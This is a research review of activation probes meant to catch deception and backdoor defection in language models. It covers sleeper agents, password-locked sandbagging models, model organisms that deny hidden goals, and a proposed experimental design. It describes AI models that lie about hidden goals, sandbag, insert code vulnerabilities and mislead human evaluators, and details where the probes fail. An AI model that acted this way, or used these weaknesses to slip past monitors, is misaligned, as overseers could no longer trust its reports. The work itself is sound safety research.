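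*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tests activation probes on 13 models trained to act on a hidden belief or habit and deny it. One model believes the user is a woman and uses feminine endings when it translates the user's words into French, but it says it doesn't know the user's gender. For negatives, the paper uses the same model's answers to similar questions about things it isn't hiding, such as whether it knows the user's age.

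Detectors that use activations or output probabilities had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on lies that the researchers had prompted, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained models (chance is 0.5). The choice of negatives may not be the main reason for the drop, because the trained models' lies also came from training rather than from a prompt. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) have since built larger probes that work well in this setting, though one of their main tests compares the same denial from two different models.

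### The wording of the instruction

Many deception probes, including the main one that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested, are trained on pairs of texts that contain the same factual statement after different system prompts, one honest and one deceptive.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, fitted 2,000 such probes to a Gemma model with nine billion parameters. They varied the pair of system prompts, the set of facts, the layer and the tokens that the probe reads. They then used an analysis of variance to work out how much each choice mattered. In its simplest form, the share of variance due to the system prompt is

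$$\frac{\sum_g n_g(\bar{a}_g - \bar{a})^2}{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2},$$

where $a_i$ is the AUROC of probe $i$, $\bar{a}$ is the average over all the probes, and $\bar{a}_g$ is the average over the $n_g$ probes that use prompt pair $g$. The system prompt explained 70.6% of the variance, the layer 2.7%, the facts 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. On a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the system prompt explained 71.0%.

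Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive. They argue that changing the prompt from "overt lie" to "concealment" changes the kind of deception the model is meant to attempt, while changing the facts changes only the topic. To test this, they generated a dataset for each of 16 kinds of deception, using instructions worded differently from those in the data used to fit the probes. For 8 of the 16 kinds, the probe built for that kind ranked among the top three on its dataset, compared with about 3 of 16 expected by chance.

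Another explanation is that the probes detect the instruction. The two sides of each pair used to fit a probe differ only in the system prompt, so the probe's direction can include any trace of the prompt's wording or meaning. The new datasets don't rule this out, because the researchers again told the model to deceive on only one side. The 70.6% figure doesn't settle the question either, because it measures how much the prompt affects a probe's performance. A prompt could matter because it targets the right intent or because its wording happens to resemble the test prompts.

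The pool of prompts could help separate these explanations. It includes 34 pairs that only reword the contrast between honesty and dishonesty, such as "Always tell the truth" against "Always tell lies", without targeting a particular kind of deception. If performance varied as much among these rewordings as among the 16 kinds of deception, the intent explanation would look weak. Natarajan and colleagues report a single figure for the system prompt and do not separate the rewordings from the kinds of deception.

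One example from Natarajan and colleagues fits well with the rival explanation that the probe responds to the instruction. A system prompt tells the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, even if that means leaving things out. An airline executive then asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before two crashes. The model answers truthfully, but the standard probe flags the answer as deceptive. The researchers suggest that the probe may treat honesty as deceptive when the role calls for a lie, but a probe that responded to the instruction would also flag this answer. A probe built from the "overt lie" prompts classified it correctly, so the problem doesn't affect every instruction pair equally.

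*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a more direct test. The researchers replaced the model's answers with text that makes no claim about the value in question, so neither condition contained a lie to detect. The probes still separated honest from deceptive instructions. On the model's real answers, probes of this kind didn't consistently score lies higher than honest answers. Together, these results favour the explanation that the probes detect the instruction rather than the lie, at least in the game studied.

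### Prompts that look like tests

Probes for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, have a similar problem with format. Researchers often fit these probes by comparing benchmark questions with real users' messages. Benchmark questions tend to have a rigid layout, often with lettered options, that users' messages usually lack.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) used four groups of prompts to separate format from context in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The first two groups were ordinary benchmark questions and ordinary user messages. The third was user messages that another AI model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote as benchmark questions. The fourth was the opening lines of dialogues from a reasoning benchmark, which read like ordinary conversation. The standard probe was fitted only on the first two groups, with their lengths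 matched, and a second probe was fitted on all four. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as a test.

| Prompts | Format | Standard probe | Probe fitted on all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | Free-form | 0% | 100% |
| Users' messages | Free-form | 0% | 0% |
| Users' messages rewritten as benchmark questions | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

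The standard probe sorts the prompts almost entirely by format. Making the tone more formal while keeping the layout free-form made almost no difference, so the probe isn't just responding to formal language.

However, the 94.5% might not all be mistakes. A user's question with four answer options added looks like a test, and a model that recognised tests by their appearance would probably treat it as one. The same model would also miss the dialogue lines, which look like small talk. The experiment shows that the standard probe can't separate format from awareness, but not that the model lacks awareness.

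The second probe's success is also hard to interpret. Devbunova takes it as evidence that a probe can learn the context once format no longer predicts the label. But DeepSeek-V3 wrote all the benchmark-style prompts labelled as ordinary use and none of the real benchmark questions, so the probe may have learned to recognise rewritten text. The two free-form groups also came from different datasets. The held-out prompts came from the same four sources as the fit set, so the test can't rule out that the probe learned differences between sources. Testing it on a fifth group from a new source would be a useful check.

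Prompt format needs to be matched in the test set as well as the fit set. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* fits its probe on 16 pairs of prompts with the same task, style and length, which differ only in whether the wording suggests a test. It then scores the probe on real chats, school maths problems and two other benchmarks, which differ in format, so a probe that also responded to format could score well. The tests of Anthropic's defection probes have the same weakness with the trigger, because a probe that responded to the trigger could score well on them.

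Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found that a classifier that saw only which words each prompt contained could separate the "testing" prompts from the "deployment" prompts in one widely used test set, with an AUROC of 0.993. Noël also built probe directions from 36 combinations of wording around identical tasks. Two directions from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while pairs from different wordings averaged 0.37. Across four Qwen models, differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores.

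Noël's most useful control is a direction with its meaning removed. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the activations for the two sides of pair $i$, the usual direction is the average of $a_i - b_i$. The control multiplies each difference by a random sign:

$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,(a_i - b_i), \qquad s_i \in \{-1, +1\}.$$

This control keeps the same activations but scrambles which side counts as a test. It gets the same advantages as the real probe, including the choice of the best layer and a sign that can flip to improve the score. The scrambled directions reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores, measured as the distance of the AUROC from 0.5. Noël concludes only that these scores are weak evidence that models notice tests, not that models fail to notice them.

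Anthropic could have applied this control to its set of 50 yes-or-no questions. It wouldn't work on the single "helpful AI" pair, because changing the sign of one pair only reverses the direction.

### Harmless habits from fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also give a model habits unrelated to deception that still raise its probe scores. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested this with two competing teams. The red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. It also gave some of the models odd but harmless habits. The blue team had to find the sandbagging models without knowing how the red team had trained them. In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, but couldn't train the models.

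The blue team built its probes from instruction pairs, much as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did. The red team couldn't train its models against probes, but it could choose model behaviors that it expected to interfere with them. It had already seen double negatives do this in other models.

| Model | Sandbags? | Harmless habit | Deception probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes, on many tasks | None | High scores on many tasks |
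| Oak | Yes, on hacking challenges | Double negatives, repeating answer options | False alarms, and no rise when sandbagging |
| Baobab | No | Double negatives, repeating answer options | False alarms |
| Maple | No | Switching languages while reasoning | High scores against a small baseline |
| Yew | No | None | No consistent rise |

The probes clearly succeeded on Cedar. Its scores were higher without the password than with it, and higher than those of the original model before fine-tuning. The difference remained when Taylor and colleagues compared questions with the same outcome, right or wrong, so the probes weren't just detecting errors. Tic-tac-toe was an odd exception, because scores there tended to be higher when Cedar played correctly than when it blundered.

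The probes fired on Baobab's double negatives and repeated options, although it was trying to answer correctly. Oak has the same habits and does sandbag, but its probe scores didn't rise when it was sandbagging. Comparing Oak only with an ordinary model that lacked these habits could therefore have made the probes seem to detect sandbagging when they were detecting the habits. Because the red team chose the habits to make detection harder, the game doesn't show how common such false alarms would be in ordinary models.

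Maple's false alarm came from the baseline. Raw scores from different models aren't directly comparable, so the blue team measured each model's scores against its scores on a small set of harmless conversations. In the later analysis, Taylor and colleagues lined up each model $M$ with a trusted reference model on a control set $C$:

$$s'_M(x) = s_M(x) - \Big(\operatorname*{median}_{c \in C} s_M(c) - \operatorname*{median}_{c \in C} s_{\text{ref}}(c)\Big).$$

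If the conversations in $C$ happen to give Maple unusually low scores, its scores on every other task will look high. This seems to have happened, because the effect disappeared with a larger and more varied set of conversations.

Even in a larger set, the control conversations should resemble the evaluation tasks, or the probe may respond to the difference between them. But the closer the resemblance, the harder it is to be sure that the model isn't also sandbagging on the control conversations. If it is, the baseline probe score rises and sandbagging on the evaluation tasks looks normal.

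The blue team's one good check was to tell each model to sandbag and see whether the probe scores rose as performance fell. The scores didn't rise for Oak, so the team rightly disregarded that probe. But it also distrusted the probes on Cedar and relied mainly on transcripts and prompting. It classified only one of the five models correctly in the first phase, and it named Cedar as the only model it would deploy.

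### What the negatives must share

The positives and negatives in a test should share a prompt format and, ideally, come from the same model. When researchers have to compare two models, both should have the same base model and the same kind of fine-tuning, including any odd habits it taught. Instructions count as part of the format, so an honest answer from a model that was told to deceive is a particularly useful negative.

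In Anthropic's main test of the code model, the coding questions from 2023 and 2024 go to the same sleeper agent and involve the same kind of work. Neither model identity nor a general habit from fine-tuning can therefore explain why the probe separates the two sets. But the trigger condition differs between them, so a defection probe could pass every control for identity, format and habits and still detect only that condition.

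## Tests with a different trigger or none

If a probe detects only one model's trigger condition, it should fail on a model with a different trigger, and it should have nothing to detect in a model without one. Fitting a new probe to each model weakens this test, because each probe can learn to detect that model's trigger. Lies that don't depend on a trigger are a harder test for the probe, but researchers then need another way to know when the model is lying.

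### Several backdoors in six models

Mahmoud and colleagues used their defection probe for both detection and steering. They planted backdoors in six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They rebuilt Anthropic's probe from 50 yes-or-no questions, including "Are you a helpful AI?" and "Are you waiting for a trigger?" For each backdoor, they scored 100 prompts with the trigger and the same prompts with only the trigger removed.

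The table gives the average AUROC for each model. The first column of scores appears to use a direction fitted on each backdoored model. The second uses the direction from the jailbreak model, which complies with harmful requests, and applies it unchanged to the other backdoors. The last uses a direction from a single source backdoor, calculated as the average activation on triggered prompts minus the average on clean ones.

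| Model | Probe fitted on each backdoored model | Jailbreak model's probe | Triggered-minus-clean direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.636 | 0.528 | 0.651 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.625 | 0.594 | 0.466 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.672 | 0.698 | 0.672 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.566 | 0.655 | 0.650 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.604 | 0.739 | 0.629 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.396 | 0.591 | 0.493 |

These scores are far below Anthropic's 99%, even though the labels still record only whether the trigger is present. A text search for the trigger would score 1.

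These results are evidence against the simplest version of the trigger objection, because the probes do poorly even though every positive example contains the trigger, no negative example does, and the models respond to it. A trigger produces a near-perfect score only if it moves the activations far enough along the probe's direction. In the simple model of activations used earlier, a probe aligned with the gap as well as Anthropic's would score 0.64 if the gap were about one-seventh as large. Mahmoud and colleagues fine-tuned their models lightly, with one pass through the data and a small set of added weights, so their backdoors may have changed the activations less.

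Some of the scores behind these averages are well below 0.5. On Gemma-3-12B, the probe scored 0.85 for the refusal backdoor but 0.16 for the one that makes the model give harmful advice when the prompt names a certain country. A score of 0.16 means the probe separates the prompts well but ranks them backwards. Flipping the probe's sign for each backdoor where it scored below 0.5 would raise this model's average from 0.60 to 0.77, but a defender couldn't do that without knowing the trigger.

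It is unclear how much these results show about defection probes in general. The triggered-minus-clean direction did no better, scoring only 0.37 to 0.75 even on the jailbreak backdoor it was apparently derived from. A direction fitted on triggered and clean prompts should separate them if their activations differ much, so the difference may have been small.

### The same prompts in a clean model

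Mahmoud and colleagues also compared each backdoored model with the clean model it came from, giving both the same triggered prompts. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into features, then measured how much more active each feature $i$ was in the backdoored model:

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big(z_i^{\text{backdoored}}(p_j) - z_i^{\text{clean}}(p_j)\Big)$$

Here $z_i(p_j)$ is the feature's activation on prompt $p_j$. Both models receive the same prompts, including the trigger, so a feature that only registers the trigger's text should cancel out. The remaining difference comes from the backdoor training. It could be a check of the trigger condition, preparation for the coming behaviour, or a side effect of fine-tuning that would appear on any prompt. Researchers could remove the side effects by measuring the same difference on clean prompts and subtracting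 it. But the trigger condition and the behaviour still occur together, so this comparison can't distinguish checking the condition from preparing the behaviour.

Five features were among the ten that changed most for at least two of the three backdoors used to find them. Suppressing one of these features cut the success of the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor by 96% and that of the country backdoor by 79%, whereas subtracting the defection direction had cut them by only 3.8% and 38.4%. Much of what makes these backdoors work therefore seems to lie outside the direction derived from the yes-or-no questions.

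The shared features didn't work on every backdoor. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained a model on data that linked dates in 2027 with Israeli content. When given a 2027 date and asked for the world's best intelligence agency, the model favoured Mossad. The shared features were not strongly active in this model, and suppressing them didn't reliably stop the behaviour. Two other features, both specific to Hebrew text and Israel, controlled it. A detector built on the shared features could miss a backdoor like this one.

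### When the trigger restores good behaviour

Mahmoud and colleagues' password-locked model responds that it can't follow an instruction when the prompt lacks the password. If prompts with the password are labelled positive, a probe that detects the trigger should score above 0.5, and one that detects misbehaviour should score below 0.5.

Most of the probes did neither. Those fitted on the locked models scored between 0.46 and 0.66 in five of the six models. The Llama probes scored 0.11, which is what a behaviour predictor might score. But they also scored only 0.31 and 0.26 on the ordinary refusal and sentiment backdoors, so their sign may have been wrong for this model.

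The jailbreak model's direction gives a clearer result on Llama, scoring between 0.63 and 0.70 on four ordinary backdoors and 0.33 on the password lock. We would expect this pattern if the direction followed misbehaviour. In the other five models, however, its scores on the lock ranged from 0.51 to 0.66, so it didn't reverse in any of them.

Steering also affects a password-locked model differently from a jailbreak model. When Mahmoud and colleagues amplified one of the five shared features, the locked model answered every prompt even without the password, while the jailbreak model complied with 58% of harmful requests. The feature probably doesn't represent harmful intent, since amplifying it made the locked model more helpful.

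Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the shared features switch the model into whatever mode the attacker trained. The amplified feature might just represent compliance, since amplifying it made the refusal model refuse only 1% of clean prompts. That would explain the lock and the jailbreak, but not why amplifying the feature also produced the wrong sentiment label 89% of the time.

### Misleading people without a trigger

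The model in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* had no trigger, and the modified version of Anthropic's probe described earlier detected its incorrect programs little better than chance. The model's reward may help explain why. Wen and colleagues first trained a seven-billion-parameter coding model to imitate correct programs, then rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study had also relied on a few simple tests. Ten students then had ten minutes per program to decide whether it was correct. Reinforcement learning raised the share of programs they approved by 14.3 percentage points but barely improved correctness.

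The reward never required the model to know that a program was wrong. The model could have learned to write dense code that passes simple tests without representing the remaining errors, in which case a lie detector would have nothing to detect. A poor choice of layer or training settings is a less likely explanation, because Wen and colleagues reported the probe's best AUROC across all the layers and settings they tried.

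Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, argue that major bugs made the training setup unrealistic and easy to exploit. They corrected one experiment and found no evidence for the original claims. This makes the model a weaker example of deception that arises from ordinary training, but it doesn't overturn the probe result, because the corrected experiment concerned question answering and the probe test used programs.

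### Beliefs and reflexes

A better test needs models that know they are saying something false. Cooney and colleagues define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. A false denial that is only a conditioned reflex, like those Smith and colleagues describe, does not meet this definition, so a lie detector should not flag it.

Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open model organisms and found little evidence that the models had the necessary beliefs. For some families, the developers had checked only the behaviour. Taylor and colleagues, who built the sandbagging models described earlier, wrote that theirs "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". Cooney and colleagues recommend against using models whose lies may be reflexes, and think this may include most password-locked models.

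Many of these organisms are built on Llama 3.3 70B, which often gives unreliable answers about itself. When Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary version about four hidden behaviours that nobody had trained into it, it falsely reported having them on 17.5–20% of the questions. Two newer Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%.

They therefore built 13 organisms of their own from those two Qwen models, covering seven hidden behaviours. For each organism, they described the behaviour in a system prompt and recorded the base model's reasoning and answers. Another model made small edits to these transcripts. They then fine-tuned the base model on the edited transcripts without the system prompt.

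The finished organisms reason openly about their hidden behaviour before denying it. Cooney and colleagues kept only the denials where the reasoning showed the belief. They also tested whether the belief affected other tasks. The organisms trained to believe the user had a particular gender acted on that belief in 60% of new scenarios for one base model and 78% for the other. The maths organisms, which underperform on questions in English, reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions.

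Cooney and colleagues tested three detectors besides a judge that reads the reasoning. The table gives the three detectors' median scores on these organisms. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies that a detector catches and the share of honest answers that it labels as honest.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probe built from honest and dishonest instructions | 0.52 | 0.75 |
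| Probe built from answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using the model's answers to unrelated questions | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The instruction probe's two scores show that part of the problem is the threshold. Its AUROC of 0.75 means it often ranks lies above honest answers, but its threshold, which flags 1% of ordinary chats, is wrong for these models. The threshold also affected an earlier result on one role-playing test, where the share of lies that the original probe caught fell from 96% to 73.2% after Cooney and colleagues corrected what they believe is a calibration error in Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' code.

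The low scores also have different causes. Instead of training a model, Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary one the gender organisms' instructions in a system prompt. The instruction probe still performed at chance, so it seems to detect this kind of lie poorly whether the model is trained or prompted to tell it. The "Did you lie?" probe reached 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its lower score on the trained organisms.

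The judge that read the models' reasoning did best, at 0.82, but it had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had kept only the lies that were visible in that reasoning. They acknowledge that this is circular, since researchers need evidence of what a model believes to prove that it is lying, and collecting that evidence is already a form of lie detection. Their test therefore can't include lies that leave no readable trace.

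### The weak hope and the strong hope

The weak hope for lie detectors, as Cooney and colleagues define it, is that they will be useful alongside other auditing tools even if they detect only something correlated with lying. A probe that responds to a trigger condition could be useful in this way.

The strong hope is that detectors could support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has a certain goal, with at least 95% probability". That requires a very reliable detector of the belief itself. Suppose an auditor thinks a model's denial is equally likely to be a lie or the truth, and has a detector that catches 65% of lies and clears 65% of honest answers. If the detector clears the denial, the probability of a lie falls only from 50% to 35%. Lowering it to 5% would require a detector that is right 95% of the time on both lies and honest answers.

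Cooney and colleagues conclude that the strong hope is far out of reach and that the weak one is plausible. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) give another reason for caution in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They fine-tuned Gemma models to report whether they had lied, training on half of the lie categories and testing on the rest. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the categories used in training but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new ones.

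The detectors transferred best between lies that looked alike. One trained on models that denied being able to draw with text characters also worked on models that deliberately played chess badly. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that some of their labelled lies were reflexes, and that some prompts may have changed what the model believed. In either case, a detector could score well by learning the surface form of each category. These detectors were fine-tuned models rather than activation probes, but a probe could also learn surface form.

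### The same denial from two models

Hollinsworth and colleagues report much better results with larger probes and more data. They try to detect what they call knowing falsehoods, statements that the model believes are false, regardless of intent. They trained on 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a falsehood that can be identified from the transcript itself, such as an assistant contradicting an earlier tool result. For hidden goals, they mostly use a small transformer that reads six layers at every token of the last question and answer.

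In one test, a model with a hidden goal and a model without it both denied having it. The researchers removed the models' reasoning, so a monitor that saw only the remaining text couldn't tell the lies from the honest denials. The probe separated them with an AUROC of 99.5%. At a threshold set on other data, it flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials.

The identity of the model could explain this result, though the text can't, because all the lies come from one fine-tuned model and all the honest denials from another. Hollinsworth and colleagues' main test controls for this by comparing false and honest denials from the same model. They asked each of eight organisms about its own hidden goal and about goals it didn't have. Seven of the organisms come from Cooney and colleagues, and Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the eighth to promote a fictional company called Bird Labs.

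After each denial, they asked "Did you respond truthfully?" and took the difference between the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". They also calculated a score from the model's own probabilities for those answers:

$$s_{\text{self}} = \log p(\text{No}) - \log p(\text{Yes})$$

In the results table, "Lies caught" is the share of lies that the probe flags at a threshold where it wrongly flags at most 2% of that organism's honest denials.

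| Hidden behaviour | Probe AUROC | Model's own probabilities, AUROC | Lies caught by the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering users away from harming animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% |
| Praising the work of Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% |
| Inventing citations on AI safety | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% |
| Promoting itself over other assistants | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% |
| Getting maths wrong in English | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% |
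| Assuming that the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Assuming that the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% |
| Promoting Bird Labs | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% |

The lies in the 99.5% test came from the Bird Labs model, on which the probe clearly works best. The probe is unlikely to be detecting only that model's identity, because it scores near-perfectly on the model's denials but gives its honest answers low scores. It does much worse on other model organisms, missing more than 60% of the lies at the 2% threshold on four of the eight.

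The models' own yes-or-no probabilities did about as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 91.3% against 90.8%. In Anthropic's tests of the sleeper agent, by contrast, asking the model did no better than chance, while the probe was almost perfect. One difference is that the sleeper agent wrote out its reasoning before answering, and that reasoning could lead to a denial. For these organisms, it isn't clear that the probe detects anything that their immediate yes-or-no probabilities don't.

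The comparison within each organism also has a weakness, because questions about the model's real goal cover different topics from questions about other goals, and fine-tuning may have changed how the model processes its own topic. Comparing two models on the same text removes the difference in topic, but the models themselves differ. The Bird Labs organism allows a test in which both the text and the model stay nearly the same.

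### One line in the system prompt

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the Bird Labs model to pursue its goal only for business customers. The last line of its system prompt gives the customer's tier, either "enterprise" or "free". The model recommended Bird Labs on 158 of 159 questions about graphics processors when the tier was "enterprise", and on none when it was "free". It denied having the goal in both tiers.

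The tier line is effectively a trigger, but both the lies and the honest denials in the enterprise test contain it. A detector of the string "enterprise" would therefore have an AUROC of 50%, whereas the probe's was 99.7%. When the researchers changed the line to "free" and asked about the same goals, the probe's AUROC fell to 75%, and it flagged only 2% of the denials of the Bird Labs goal.

The drop shows that the topic of the question alone can't explain the 99.7%. The remaining 75% may come from the topic, or from a trace of the goal that is still present in the model in the free tier.

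A probe that detects the trigger conditions could still produce this pattern if it required both the enterprise line and a question about the Bird Labs goal. The model's denial is a lie under those same conditions, so the test doesn't separate detecting the conditions from detecting the lie. A detector of a lasting goal fits less well, because the model's weights contain the goal in both tiers but the probe detects it in only one. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model adopts a different persona in the free tier, one that may "believe" it has no hidden goal. An auditor who tested only the free tier could wrongly conclude that the model had no hidden goal.

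### The maths organism and an example in context

The probe did worst on the organism that gets maths wrong in English. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that this model doesn't fully believe it has the goal when someone simply asks about it. In its reasoning, it tends to say "I am trained to" underperform, whereas the gender organisms say that they know the user's gender. An activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, also did worst on the maths organism, with an AUROC of 80%.

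They then put an example of the behaviour into the conversation, in which the model answered a maths question wrongly and then denied underperforming. This raised the probe's AUROC from 63% to 93%. Similar examples also raised the scores for the other seven organisms, though mostly by less.

Hollinsworth and colleagues take this as evidence that the example made the model aware of its goal. But the example also brought back the trigger, because every false denial now follows an English maths question and a wrong answer. The honest denials follow questions from other organisms' topics, which don't set off this model's hidden behaviour. The probe reads only the final question and answer, but attention can carry information about the earlier mistake to those tokens. A probe that detected the trigger or the mistake would therefore improve whether or not the model was aware of its goal.

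Because the organism answers maths correctly in Spanish, researchers could use a Spanish maths question as a control, placing it before the same English question about underperforming. If the score rose as much as before, neither the trigger nor the wrong answer could explain the rise.

### Why the two teams disagree

The headline figures exaggerate the difference between Hollinsworth and colleagues' results and those of Cooney and colleagues. Cooney and colleagues' best probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.65, which depends on a threshold, but its median AUROC was 0.75. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe had a median AUROC of 0.94 on the seven organisms that both teams studied, with honest answers to similar control questions as negative examples. That leaves a difference of 0.19 in median AUROC to explain.

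Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe outperforms Cooney and colleagues' partly because it is larger. Hollinsworth and colleagues also trained ordinary linear probes on their data, each reading one layer, and these had medians from 0.74 to 0.86 across the four deeper layers. The larger probe accounts for about half of the gap at the layer where the linear probe does best, and all of it at the layer where the linear probe does worst and only matches Cooney and colleagues' probe.

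The probes' training data is another likely cause. Cooney and colleagues trained their probe on each organism's answers about which country a famous city is in, while the newer probes were trained on 28 families of transcripts. The two teams also used different questions and some different base models. Hollinsworth and colleagues haven't separated the effects of these differences, but they found that the source of the questions mattered little.

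The larger probe did no better on the maths organism, scoring 0.70 compared with about 0.74 for Cooney and colleagues' probe. Both teams kept only lies that were visible in the model's reasoning, so neither result applies to a model that conceals a goal without writing about it.

### Lies that nobody planted

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested their probes on false statements that no researcher had trained into the model. Models developed in China sometimes give false answers to politically sensitive questions. They asked six such models 90 of these questions and had an outside model judge the answers. Every probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model when they added a follow-up question.

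This is good evidence that a high score doesn't require a planted trigger. But the researchers used only answers that the judge rated as clearly deceptive or fully truthful, which left out more than 80% of each model's answers. The truthful answers came from between two and 22 questions, depending on the model, so a probe could have separated some of the answers by topic.

Another test controls for the topic by comparing two answers to the same question. The researchers chose multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten. They then added a hint pointing to a different answer and sampled up to 16 responses, looking for one that followed the hint and one that kept the original answer. The visible responses couldn't mention the hint, and the researchers removed the reasoning. They then asked whether the model would have given the same answer without the hint.

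This test comes close to comparing two outcomes of a single prompt. The question and the hint are the same on both sides, so a probe that detected only the topic or the hint could not tell them apart. On Qwen models with at least nine billion parameters, the larger probe and the model's own probabilities both scored near the maximum.

The answers still differ in which option the model chose. A model that answers a question consistently is usually right, so most of the answers that followed the hint were probably wrong. A probe could do well by comparing the chosen option with the correct one, without detecting any decision to deceive. That is enough for Hollinsworth and colleagues, who want to detect statements that a model believes are false. But a model can follow a hint on an exam question without a hidden objective, so the probe could score just as well on a model that had none.

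## A test design that tells the explanations apart

Each control described so far rules out only one or two explanations of a probe's score, and nobody seems to have run them all on one sleeper agent. The new experiment proposed below would do so. Its predictions follow from the definitions of the four kinds of detector, not from data.

### Five models and seven comparisons

The main model is a code sleeper agent like Anthropic's, and researchers build a probe for it from yes-or-no questions. They also train four other models from the same base model:

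- The harmless twin adds a comment with the date when it gets a coding request with the 2024 cue.
- The new-trigger model inserts vulnerabilities when a coding request contains a deployment tag.
- The always-on model inserts vulnerabilities in all its code.
- The secure model learns from the same coding questions with secure answers.

Each comparison has its own matched prompts, and the probe "fires" if it gives the test prompts higher scores than the matched ones.

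| Comparison | Model | Test prompts | Matched prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered general question | Sleeper agent | General questions with the 2024 cue | The same questions with the 2023 cue |
| Near-miss prompt | Sleeper agent | 2023 coding tasks that quote "Current year: 2024" from a log file | The same tasks quoting "Current year: 2022" |
| Harmless model, same trigger | Harmless twin | Coding questions with the 2024 cue | The same questions with the 2023 cue |
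| Same behaviour, new trigger | New-trigger model | Coding questions with the tag | The same questions without the tag |
| Always-on model, no trigger | Always-on model | Coding questions with no year or tag | The same prompts in the secure model |
| Insecure code openly requested | Sleeper agent | 2023 requests for a vulnerable teaching example | 2023 requests for the corrected version |
| Same goal, different behaviour | Always-on model | Requests to review vulnerable code | The same prompts in the secure model |

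Two of these comparisons are between models, so researchers should first subtract each model's median score on ordinary general questions. All probe scores use the sleeper agent's direction unchanged.

### What each explanation predicts

The table shows whether the probe should fire under each explanation.

| Comparison | Trigger-string detector | Trigger-condition detector | Behaviour predictor | Objective detector |
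|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered general question | Yes | No | No | Unclear |
| Near-miss prompt | Yes | No | No | No |
| Harmless model, same trigger | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Same behaviour, new trigger | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Always-on model, no trigger | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Insecure code openly requested | No | No | Yes | No |
| Same goal, different behaviour | No | No | No | Yes |

One cell is marked "unclear" because a model can hold a goal while it has no chance to act on it. For example, a sleeper agent that aims to sabotage software can't do so when it answers a history question. A detector that tracks the goal only while the model acts on it would not fire on that question, but one that tracks readiness to act might fire on any question from 2024. A detector of a permanent goal would fail even the original test on coding questions, so the rest of the column assumes a detector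 that tracks a goal while the model is acting on it. Hollinsworth and colleagues had the same problem when their Bird Labs model's goal was inactive, and they warn that probing may miss a risk if the scheming persona isn't active at the time.

The near-miss prompts contain the exact trigger string, but only as data for the code to process. The prompt's own header still gives the year as 2023. A trigger-condition detector should therefore give these prompts a low score. An intermediate score would not be surprising, though, because the near-miss results in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* suggest that checking a condition can change a model's activations even when the condition fails.

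A trigger-condition detector should also ignore the new tag, since the 2024 condition doesn't hold. But the two backdoored models might share a general signal that some learned condition has been met. In that case the probe would fire on the new trigger but not on the always-on model, which has no trigger condition.

Training a model to write insecure code in every answer often changes more than its code. *Conditional misalignment* describes models trained this way that also lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice. It is therefore more plausible that an always-on model has a goal than that a model with only a narrow coding habit does. An always-on model can still pick up a trigger by accident. When 90% of the training data was insecure code and the rest was ordinary chat, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time under normal prompts. The rate was 25% when a system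 prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string. For this reason, the review requests in the last comparison stay close to code.

Researchers shouldn't train the always-on model to approve vulnerable code in reviews, because approval might then be just a second habit. If it approves such code without that training, and the secure model doesn't, a shared goal behind both habits becomes a better explanation. A probe that predicts harmful output of any kind would also fire here, so this comparison alone can't show that a probe detects an objective.

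### When the user asks for the vulnerability

Suppose a teacher asks the sleeper agent for a function with a database vulnerability for students to find, and the header gives the year as 2023. The model is about to write much the same code as it would when defecting, but the user knows about the flaw and wants it there. A probe that predicts behaviour should fire, but one that detects a hidden objective should not.

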